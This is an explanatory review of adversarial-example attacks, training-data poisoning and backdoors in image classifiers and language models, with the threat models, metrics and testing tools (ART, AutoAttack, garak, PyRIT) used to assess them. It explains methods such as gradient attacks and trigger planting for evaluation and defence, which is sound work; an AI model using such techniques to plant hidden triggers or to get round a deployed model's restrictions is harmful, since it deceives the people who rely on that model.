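# Adversarial robustness and backdoor testing tools for machine learning models: what they test and how results transfer

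## Adversarial examples, backdoors and the terms of a test

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against those attacks. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts a large set of stored numbers, called weights, until the program's answers fit the examples. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, so nobody can find its weak points just by reading the rules. Robustness testing tools look for weak points an attacker could use. Some attack the model by searching for inputs that fool it, and others inspect it for behaviour that somebody hid there before it reached its user.

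*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates early cases of models being fooled through their inputs to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks, the type of model behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Research on hidden behaviour in image classifiers began in 2017 with the paper *BadNets*.

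### Small changes and how to measure them

Take a model $f$ that sorts pictures into classes, and a picture $x$ that it gets right. An adversarial example is an altered picture $x + d$, where someone chose the change $d$ so that

$$f(x+d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand condition requires the model's answer to change, and the right-hand one limits the size of the change to the input to $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the perturbation budget. This limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Without it, an attacker could repaint a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a model that then answered "speed limit" would be right. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer. Researchers call these evasion attacks because the attacker changes only the inputs to a finished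 model, not its training.

There are three common ways to measure the size of $d$, and they can give very different results. The $\ell_0$ size is the number of pixels changed. The $\ell_2$ size is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single pixel.

In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), hardly anyone will notice if every pixel is brightened by 0.01. That change has an $\ell_0$ size of 10,000, the maximum possible, an $\ell_2$ size of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.01. Turning a single black pixel white also gives an $\ell_2$ size of 1, but the $\ell_0$ size is only 1 and the $\ell_\infty$ size is 1, its maximum. A white sticker over a black patch of 20 by 20 pixels has an $\ell_2$ size of 20 and an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1.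 Showing that a model withstands every change up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in $\ell_\infty$ therefore doesn't show whether it withstands stickers, even though a sticker on a road sign would not seem unusual to a passer-by.

These measures suit images and sound, where a value can change by a tiny amount. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Program files and network traffic must still work after they are altered. Vassilev and colleagues describe two network security studies in which attacks borrowed from image research produced inputs that could not exist in practice. A budget for such data has to be a list of permitted edits, with an argument that each one preserves the meaning or function.

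### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a patch in a picture, a phrase in a prompt or some other condition. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it for language models as a conditional policy. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces output $y$ when it receives input $x$, and $T$ for the trigger. Then

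$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ is in } x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour that the attacker wants. The same definition serves for an image classifier if $T$ is a patch and $y$ a class.

Real backdoors are less exact than the formula, because part of a trigger can be enough to activate them. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a backdoor in several language models with a trigger five tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), then tried random selections of those tokens. In their smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the target behaviour about half the time. Another model family responded much less to partial triggers, and the team saw no clear pattern by size. When partial triggers work, testers can expose a compromised model without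 recovering the exact trigger.

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with training examples. In BadNets, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the attackers' choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program called TrojAI, list two other methods: editing the model's weights directly, and altering its architecture, for example by building in a malicious version of a standard component. They also mention attacks that worked by tampering with only 0.005% of the training data, or one example in 20,000.

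Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors. The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues defines a trojan, an older name for a backdoor, as having a trigger that rarely occurs in normal use, because users would otherwise notice a problem. A test set drawn from normal use will therefore contain few or no triggers, and a backdoored model will score as well on it as a clean one.

A learned backdoor is also a different thing from malicious program code in a model file. Some file formats can carry instructions that the computer executes when someone opens the file, and an attacker can use them to steal passwords or install software. That attack hits the computer, and it works even if the model's answers are flawless. A backdoor in the weights contains no instructions at all. It consists of numbers among millions or billions of other numbers, and it does its damage through the model's answers. Vassilev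 and colleagues accordingly think that conventional vulnerability scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, while a poisoned model calls for new methods. A file can pass a scan for malicious code and still hold a backdoor. (Architectural backdoors sit awkwardly in between, since they live in the model's design, which is partly code.)

### One misread stop sign, four causes

Suppose a car's camera system reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign because low sun has washed out the lettering. This is an ordinary error because nobody intended it. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) classify resistance to glare, snow and sensor noise as non-adversarial robustness. They use the term adversarial robustness only for resistance to changes that someone made to mislead the model.

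Or perhaps somebody obtained a copy of the finished model, computed a pattern of black and white stickers that would fool it, and stuck them on the sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example. Nobody had tampered with the training, and the attacker exploited a weakness it had left in the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put such stickers on real road signs.

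An attacker plants a backdoor long before it is used. For example, the attacker secretly adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to the training data, labelled "speed limit". Months later, an accomplice puts a yellow square on a real stop sign. The accomplice doesn't need a copy of the model or have to compute anything.

The fourth possibility is a natural trojan. Suppose the training photographs of speed limit signs came mostly from one town that puts a round blue inspection label on its signs, and the model learned to use the label as a shortcut for "speed limit". No attacker planted the shortcut, but anyone who discovers it can put a blue label on a stop sign, and it will work much as the yellow square does.

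The stickers, the yellow square and the blue label all change the model's answer when added. The cases differ in the model's history, but the weights don't record who put what into the training data, or why. Reese and colleagues report that natural trojans, such as a model's learned association of cows with grass, make it hard to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. They also describe backdoors whose trigger is something already in the picture, such as a red car, so the attacker changes only labels, not images. Researchers have computed "universal" perturbations, single small patterns that fool a clean model on most images and so behave much like triggers.

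Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and co-authors that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Khaddaj's group made progress by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A detector built on such an assumption is reliable only if the assumption holds, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

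Whether a natural trojan counts as a correct detection depends on what the tester wants to know. It does if the tester wants to know whether someone can make the model fail on demand, but it is a false alarm if the tester wants to know whether someone tampered with the model. Experiments on backdoor detectors usually test for tampering, because the experimenters know which models they tampered with. A detector can therefore lose points for flagging an exploitable model.

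### Threat models

Every adversarial or backdoor test assumes an attacker, and a threat model states what that attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST's taxonomy attempts to standardise the vocabulary, and its latest final edition is by Vassilev and colleagues. The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is a draft open for comment until 18 December 2026. It still classifies attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions through other software.

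The 2025 edition recognises three attacker goals for models that classify or predict: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong answers (an integrity violation), and extracting private information from it. For generative models such as chatbots, it adds a fourth goal, getting around the restrictions the owner placed on the model's use. Everything that happened to the stop sign, apart from the glare, is an integrity violation.

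These attacks require different capabilities. An attacker who puts computed stickers on a sign controls only the input at the time of use. A backdoor attack requires control of both the input and the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require both. Other capabilities they list include control of the weights, control of the source code, and query access, the ability to send the model inputs and see its answers. They also consider whether an attacker who can add training examples can choose the labels. Often the attacker can't, for instance when antivirus software labels the files that outsiders submit.

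A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between, such as knowledge of the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justify them as tests against the worst case. Their white-box category includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs around the particular defence in place. They consider black-box attacks the most practical.

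A model that withstands a competent white-box attack should therefore also withstand an attacker who knows less and has the same perturbation budget, but a model that fails may still be hard for a black-box attacker to break. The tester chooses the budget, $\varepsilon$, and real attackers are not bound by it.

### What the scores count

Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. A tester then attacks those 940, and the model still classifies 610 of them correctly. The model's accuracy is 94%. Its robust accuracy, the share of all test images that it still gets right after the attack, is 61%. The attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attacker got the desired result, is 330 out of 940, or about 35%.

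Another tester could divide the same 330 failures by all 1,000 images and report 33%, or add the 60 images the model got wrong before the attack and report 39%. All three figures describe the same experiment, so a success rate means little without knowing which images were counted as failures and what total they were divided by. A targeted attack would probably have a lower success rate, since a stop sign misread as a yield sign doesn't count if the attacker wanted "speed limit".

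Robust accuracy also depends on the attack. The figure of 61% means that this attack failed on 610 images. A better attack with the same budget might succeed on some of those, so 61% is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on these images. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

For a backdoor, the tester measures both the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary images. If the model reads 490 of 500 stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs, the attack success rate is 98%. Accuracy on ordinary images may remain at 94%. Together, these numbers show how well the attacker planted the backdoor, but not how hard it would be to find.

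Backdoor detectors require a different metric. A detector typically gives each model a suspicion score, and the user picks a threshold above which models are flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more backdoored models but also more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of backdoored models flagged against the share of clean models flagged at every threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under that curve, which equals the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one.

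ROC-AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean model, in which the backdoored model scores higher. If a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve such pairs. The backdoored models at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all four clean models, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than all but the clean model at 0.6. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, for a ROC-AUC of about 0.92, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

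A ROC-AUC of 0.92 does not mean that the detector is right about 92% of models. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three backdoored models and one of the four clean ones. ROC-AUC also ignores how rare backdoors are. Suppose a public collection of 10,000 models contains ten with backdoors, and a detector's threshold flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. The detector would then flag nine backdoored models and about 500 clean ones. Even with an excellent ROC-AUC, a detector can be close to useless on such a collection unless somebody has time to check every flagged model.

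### Three senses of transfer

Each of these scores comes from one model, one set of inputs and one assumed attacker. Whether it is informative about other models, inputs or attackers is a question of transfer, a term researchers use in at least three senses.

The best-known sense of transfer is from one model to another. An attacker who can't see inside the target trains or downloads a surrogate model, computes adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that this often works, and that several papers attribute it to overlap between different models' class boundaries. Transfer is also a problem for backdoor detectors, since one tuned on image classifiers may fail on language models.

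An attack that works on an image file may not transfer to a camera. In a digital test, the model receives the attacker's pixels exactly as computed. When the pattern is on a road-sign sticker, printing, poor light, an odd angle and a low-quality lens can all distort it before it reaches the model. Attackers can prepare for this by optimising the pattern over many simulated views at once, a technique called "expectation over transformation". Only tests with a real camera can show how well the simulated views match real ones.

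Security teams care most about whether test results transfer to real attacks, which is also the hardest question to study. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated many evasion attacks only in research settings. A real attacker may lack the access that the test assumed, or may have no reason to keep changes to the input small. For example, someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can take the sign down. Researchers train and compare backdoor detectors on models poisoned for the purpose, but a real attacker would try to poison a model differently.

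Good and bad results also transfer differently. A working attack shows that the model can fail under the conditions of the test, but not whether anyone outside the test could reproduce those conditions. A search that finds nothing is less conclusive, because a sound model and a poor search can produce the same score.

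## The available tools and what each one covers

Robustness testing tools differ in what they can find, what the tester has to supply and what they return. Attack libraries such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox, CleverHans and SecML-Torch take a model and some inputs, and return altered inputs that fool the model. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks published models by how well they withstand a fixed set of attacks. Backdoor benchmarks such as BackdoorBench, BackdoorLLM and BackdoorMBTI plant backdoors in models and then try defences on them. Test beds such as Armory and NIST's Dioptra run and record whole experiments. The probing tools garak and PyRIT send prompts to language models and check the replies.

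| Tools | Access needed | Models and data | Output | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, SecML-Torch | Usually the whole model; some attacks need only its answers | Mostly image classifiers; ART also takes audio, video and tables | Altered inputs, from which the tester computes robust accuracy | Stronger attacks, larger budgets, most backdoors |
| RobustBench | The whole model | Image classifiers | A ranking by robust accuracy | Other kinds of change, other data |
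| BackdoorBench, BackdoorLLM, BackdoorMBTI | The whole model and usually training data | Images; language models; images, audio and text | Attack success rate and accuracy, with and without a defence | Backdoors planted by other methods |
| Dioptra, Armory | Whatever the chosen attack needs | Whatever the user loads and the test bed supports | A record of the experiment | Attacks the user did not run |
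| garak, PyRIT | Prompts and replies only | Language models and chatbots | Prompts and replies, marked as failures or not | Prompts nobody tried, unknown triggers |

### Attack libraries

To use an attack library, the tester wraps a trained model in a small adapter, supplies labelled test inputs, and picks an attack and a perturbation budget, which limits how much each input can be changed. The library then searches for a change to each input that makes the model answer wrongly. Gradient-based attacks need access to the model's internals because they calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output. Decision-based attacks need only the model's final answers, and they search by sending many slightly different inputs.

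Foolbox offers both types, according to its entry on PyPI, the public index of Python software. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) presented a version for the neural network frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Owotogbe and colleagues count 55 attacks and no defences in Foolbox, and 18 attacks and one defence in CleverHans.

SecML-Torch works only with PyTorch. It has its own versions of three evasion attacks and includes others from Foolbox and a second library. One of the three looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget, while the other two look for the smallest change that fools the model. The user can also run several attacks together and keep the worst result for each input. SecML-Torch also supports training-time attacks that plant a backdoor or flip labels.

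Tools often borrow attacks from one another. Microsoft's Counterfit has the most attacks in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, with 82, but a Microsoft architect quoted by the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data said it builds on frameworks like ART. ART's own list includes projected gradient descent, a standard attack, four times, with three of the entries being versions for particular software. Attack counts therefore overstate the variety of attacks, and two libraries that agree on a score may have run much the same code.

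A good score from an attack library shows that the model resisted the attacks the tester ran, at the budget the tester set. It is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because a search limited to tiny changes per pixel excludes triggers like a yellow square on a stop sign.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

ART covers more ground than the other attack libraries here. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the project's home page at IBM, divides its subject into four threats:

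- Evasion changes the model's behaviour by modifying its inputs.
- Poisoning controls a model by modifying its training data.
- Extraction steals a model through queries, by using its answers to build a copy.
- Inference attacks the privacy of the training data, for instance by working out whether a particular person's record was in it.

The four need separate tests, because a classifier that withstands every evasion attack in the library may still let an attacker infer whose data it was trained on.

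According to its documentation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supports image, table, audio and video data, and tasks including classification, object detection and generation. It covers neural networks as well as decision trees and other conventional models, and has an adapter for models whose outputs are all the tester can see. Owotogbe and colleagues counted 74 attacks and 37 defences in the toolbox.

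IBM created ART and released it as open source in 2018. Version 1.0 extended it from neural networks to conventional models and tabular data. IBM Research said it added tabular data because businesses often keep their data in tables. In June 2020 ART became an "incubation" project at LF AI & Data, and it later moved to "graduated" status, which the foundation gives to mature projects. LF AI & Data dates the graduation to December 2021, but Owotogbe and colleagues date it to February 2022. VentureBeat reported that part of the work took place under Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

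The latest release of ART is 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech, a site that counts software downloads. The larger changes came in the previous release. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists support for recent versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, and a new robustness measure that uses generative models. That release also dropped two older frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that existed only for them, though the online documentation still lists both frameworks. About 37% of the downloads pepy.tech counted over three months were of versions older than 1.20.1, so a report that says "tested with ART" doesn't identify the attacks unless it gives the version.

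The Linux Foundation's undated LFX Insights dashboard for the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* labels the project active but marks it down for slow development. The project has three active maintainers who can approve changes, and the median response time is 30 days.

ART has also had a security flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious model file could run an attacker's code when one ART component, in versions up to 1.20.1, loaded it for a robustness evaluation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31229* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry, gives 12 May 2026 as the publication date. The flaw allows the file-based attack that the previous section distinguished from a learned backdoor, so anyone testing models from strangers has good reason to do it on an isolated machine.

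### What the poisoning modules do

ART's poisoning tools mostly simulate attacks so that researchers can test defences against them. They don't certify that a downloaded model is clean.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning* module makes poisoned training examples and, for some attacks, a finished model with a backdoor. A researcher who uses it knows exactly what the backdoor is, which is necessary for measuring how well a defence works.

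The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module offers four methods for detecting poisoned training data. One groups the training examples of each class by the internal values they produce in the network, and can treat the smaller group as the poisoned one. Another gives each example an outlier score. The other two check how suspect data affects performance, and one of them sorts the data by source. All four require the training data and return a report with a list of suspect examples. People who download a model seldom get its training data too, so they usually can't use these methods. Even when the data is available, the module can compute its error rates only if the user already knows which examples are poisoned.

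Two further methods, in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* module, start from a trained classifier. Neural Cleanse, a form of trigger inversion, searches for a small pattern for each class that pushes other inputs into that class. An unusually small pattern may indicate a backdoor. The toolbox's version returns a modified classifier with a function for reducing the backdoor's effect. STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each input with several others and measures how much the model's predictions vary, because a trigger tends to force the same prediction whatever else is in the image.

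Neural Cleanse and STRIP come closest to what the downloader wants, but both have major limitations. Neural Cleanse can flag a natural trojan, and it can miss a trigger that isn't a small pattern. STRIP can only detect a triggered input once it arrives, so it doesn't assess the model itself.

### Leaderboards, backdoor benchmarks and test beds

Users of an attack library choose the attack and its budget (how much it may change the input), so scores from different papers are hard to compare. RobustBench standardizes both. On one of its leaderboards, models classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and an attack may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. RobustBench scores the models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

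The ranking holds for that kind of change. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) attacked ten models from this leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43% to 71%, under additional limits, including one on the sum of all pixel changes. When each model was scored by its worst result under any of the limits, robust accuracy was 23.5 percentage points lower on average. The size of that drop depends on the budgets Talluri picked, because there is no agreed way to equate a 3% change everywhere with a large change in a few places, but a high rank clearly doesn't carry over from one limit to another.

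Backdoor benchmarks test defences against behaviour planted in a model. BackdoorBench covers image classifiers, and BackdoorLLM covers language models that generate text. The experimenter plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then measures how often the trigger works and how accurate the model is on ordinary inputs, before and after applying a defence. The differences show how much of the backdoor the defence removed and how much it reduced ordinary accuracy.

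BackdoorMBTI's *Defenses*, the documentation page of a benchmark for images, audio and text, lists the inputs and outputs of its defences. STRIP requires a backdoored model and a clean dataset, and returns a clean dataset. The method that groups training examples by internal values also requires the poisoned data, and returns a clean model and a clean dataset. Both start from a model known to have a backdoor. The benchmark can show which defence works better on such models, but the user of a model of unknown origin first needs to know whether it has a backdoor.

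Test beds organise experiments. With Dioptra, the user chooses a model, a dataset, an attack and perhaps a defence, and the software runs the combination and records it so that others can repeat it. A clean result covers only the combinations somebody chose to run. Armory restricts the choice further. Its *Poisoning* page, updated in October 2022, lists four training-time threat models: the dirty-label backdoor, which is the BadNets method; the clean-label backdoor, where the attacker adds triggers but leaves the labels correct; and two named attacks from the research literature, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent. ART also implements those last two attacks.

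### Probing tools for language models

garak and PyRIT need the least access of all these tools, since anyone who can send a prompt to a chatbot and read the reply can use them. Talluri describes garak as a scanner that tries about 100 lines of attack. PyRIT automates red teaming, which means testing a system by playing the attacker, over conversations of several turns. The usual aim is to get around the owner's restrictions, the fourth attacker goal in NIST's taxonomy. The tester gets back prompts and replies, with a judgement on whether each reply was a failure. That judgement can itself be wrong, particularly when another language model makes it.

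A model that passes a test based on a list of prompts has resisted the prompts on that list. Like an ordinary test set, the list is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. Part of a trigger may also activate the backdoor, but this helps detection only if a prompt happens to include that part. Separate scanners are designed to recover triggers from a language model's weights and behaviour.

### One framework for everything

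Talluri's Auto-ART is an attempt to combine most of these functions. It has 28 defence modules and more than 50 attacks in seven categories, ranging from image evasion to attacks on language models and AI agents. It also matches results to the requirements of documents such as the EU's AI Act.

Its main novelty is a quick check before the attacks begin. The check looks at the values in the model's last internal layer and compares the average distance between the centres of the classes, $d_{\text{between}}$, with the average distance of examples from their own class centre, $d_{\text{within}}$:

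$$\text{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

Negative values count as zero. A value near 1 means the classes are far apart relative to their spread, which should make it harder to push an input from one class into another. Ranking the ten RobustBench models by this number gives the same order as their published robust accuracies for 42 of the 45 pairs.

That is a good match, but the evidence covers much less than the framework does. All of the model experiments used those ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, so the paper has no results for the language-model and agent attacks. Talluri also used the same ten models to set the cut-offs for the quick check. A second check looks for gradient masking, a fault that makes a model appear robust because its gradients mislead the attack. The paper reports that this check caught 92% of twelve known cases, but Talluri had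 chosen the threshold to reach at least 92% on those twelve, so the figure doesn't show how well the check would work on new cases. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need resetting for other data and model types.

### How many of the tools are still maintained

Attack methods improve and the frameworks that the tools are built on change, so a library that nobody updates gradually becomes outdated. In August 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published a study of how common this is. They started with 11 tools from an earlier comparison and took 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code. They searched GitHub for each term, keeping at most ten results per search, which gave 334 further candidates. They then discarded course exercises, one-off research scripts, duplicates and the like, which left 17 new tools and a total of 28.

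Evasion makes up 89.1% of the attacks these 28 tools support, and few of the attacks involve poisoning, backdoors or model extraction. Thirteen of the tools target deep learning models in general, five target traditional machine learning, four target language-processing models and three target large language models. The other three each cover a single niche, such as models that learn from graphs.

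The researchers called a tool active if its main branch (the default version of the code) had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The five active tools were ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware (which tests detectors of malicious Windows programs) and two newer projects, ASTRA-RL and Intel's LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and the remaining one, Microsoft's PromptBench, was archived, which makes its code read-only.

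CleverHans is the clearest example of a tool that has stayed popular after maintenance stopped. Its last change was in 2023, but it gained 221 GitHub stars (bookmarks) in 2025 and has more than 6,400, the most of any tool in the study.

To estimate how long a tool stays active, Owotogbe and colleagues used a survival analysis, a method that also makes use of tools that haven't yet gone quiet. They left out PromptBench. The median time from a tool's first change to inactivity was 40.63 months, and the estimated chance of still being active after five years was about 30%. The clock stops 180 days after the last change, so the changes themselves typically ended after about 35 months. (That is probably the origin of a second median in the paper, 34.7 months.)

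The word "inactive" covers different situations, though. Six of the 22 inactive tools had received changes earlier in 2025, and Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool may be stable and usable. AutoAttack, last changed in 2023, also counts as inactive, but this stability is useful for a leaderboard because scores from a changing attack would not be comparable from year to year. The search also favoured popular Python projects and didn't pick up RobustBench, Dioptra, garak, PyRIT or the backdoor benchmarks discussed above, so the figures can't be extended to them.

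Outdated attacks inflate robustness scores because they miss images that stronger attacks would break. The model in the earlier example classified 940 of 1,000 images correctly, and a good attack broke 330 of those, for a robust accuracy of 61%. If the strongest attack in an outdated library broke only 200, the tester would report 74% for the same model. If a competitor tested a slightly better model with a current library and got 65%, a buyer comparing the two scores would choose the worse model.

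An old attack library that is incompatible with a new framework may crash, which the tester will notice. It is worse if the attack runs but computes its gradients incorrectly, because the failed attacks then look like robustness. One simple safeguard is to run the tool first on a model it is known to break. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact tool version, framework versions, settings and date with every result, so that others can later tell which attacks a model faced.

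## How attack libraries measure robustness to adversarial examples

An attack library measures robustness by running an attack against a fixed model on a fixed set of test images. For each image, the attack searches for a change within a fixed perturbation budget that makes the model misclassify the image. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

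True robust accuracy is a stricter measure, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, defines as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can test every change, because an image in the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 colour values and the usual budget lets each one move up to eight brightness levels either way. That allows up to $17^{3072}$ versions of a single image, so an attack has to pick out the few most likely to fool the model.

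In a demonstration that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, a model classifies 46 of 50 images correctly. One attack fools it on 19 of those 46, and a second attack fools it on one of the remaining 27. The model still classifies 26 of the 50 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 52%. An ordinary gradient attack on the same images had given a robust accuracy of 58%.

### The search for a damaging change

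The standard formulation turns the search into a maximisation problem. A loss $L$ is a number that measures how badly the model's output $f(x)$ fits the correct label $y$. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

$$\max_{d}\; L(f(x+d),\,y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|d\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+d \ \text{ is a valid image.}$$

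The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The loss only approximates the tester's goal of a wrong answer, so the attack also has to check whether the model's answer has changed.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap way to search. They compute the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per input value showing how fast the loss rises as that value increases. They then move every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

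$$d = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

A model with three input values is small enough to attack by hand. Let its weights be 2, −1 and 0.5. The model multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero and "speed limit" if it is below. Suppose some stop sign gets a score of 0.30, and the budget lets each value move by 0.1. To push the score down as far as possible, the attack lowers the first and third values and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The new score is

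$$0.30 - 0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.30 - 0.35 = -0.05,$$

and the model now answers "speed limit". No other change within the budget lowers the score further. The answer can flip only if the budget exceeds 0.30/3.5, or about 0.086, so at a budget of 0.08 this input is provably safe. The limits on valid inputs can matter too. If the first value were already at its minimum, the attack could lower the score by only 0.15, and the answer would stand.

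Random noise would probably have missed this weakness. If each value moves up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations flips the answer, and that chance shrinks quickly as inputs are added. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that changing each input of a linear model by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift its score by up to $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of the weights. This maximum grows with every added input, while random changes mostly cancel out. With 3,072 weights of equal size, a typical random shift is about 55 times smaller than the worst one, so a model's resistance to noise is poor evidence that it will resist an attacker.

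In the first tests of the one-step method, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the full range, which left the handwritten digits readable to people. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A small neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

For a linear model, one step finds the worst change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that it fails. The networks were less linear along the direction of the one-step attack than along random directions. The attack still works, but the gradient at the original image is reliable only close to that image.

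The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\Big(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection, which moves any image outside the permitted region to the nearest permitted one. If a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03, and the steps would take it to 0.54, the projection sets it to 0.53. This version is for the $\ell_\infty$ measure. Under $\ell_2$, the attack follows the gradient itself and the projection shrinks the whole change. Testers often run PGD several times from random starting points inside the budget, because a run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

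### AutoAttack

PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so a large number of steps says little about an attack's strength. They built AutoAttack so that testers would have nothing to tune. It combines four attacks:

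- Auto-PGD with the usual loss, called cross-entropy. It starts with large steps. If progress stalls, it halves the step size and goes back to the best image found so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at several wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The attack succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

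The second loss is there because cross-entropy can leave an attack with no direction to follow. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1, which the standard conversion turns into a probability of about 87% for the top class. Multiply all of the model's scores by 100 and it still makes the same decisions on every image, but the probability becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's loss uses a ratio instead. For a correctly classified image with ordered scores $z_1 > z_2 > z_3$, it is

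$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3},$$

which is −0.5 both for 5, 3, 1 and for 500, 300, 100. (AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that aims at a chosen wrong class.) The choice of loss can decide the whole result. On one published model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while the version with the ratio left 0%.

Croce and Hein use the same settings for every model and dataset. This is safe largely because the attacks fail in different circumstances. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it, so one badly suited attack does no harm as long as another works. Their results for three CIFAR-10 models, at a budget of about 8/255 per colour value, show how much the pattern varies:

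| Training method | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

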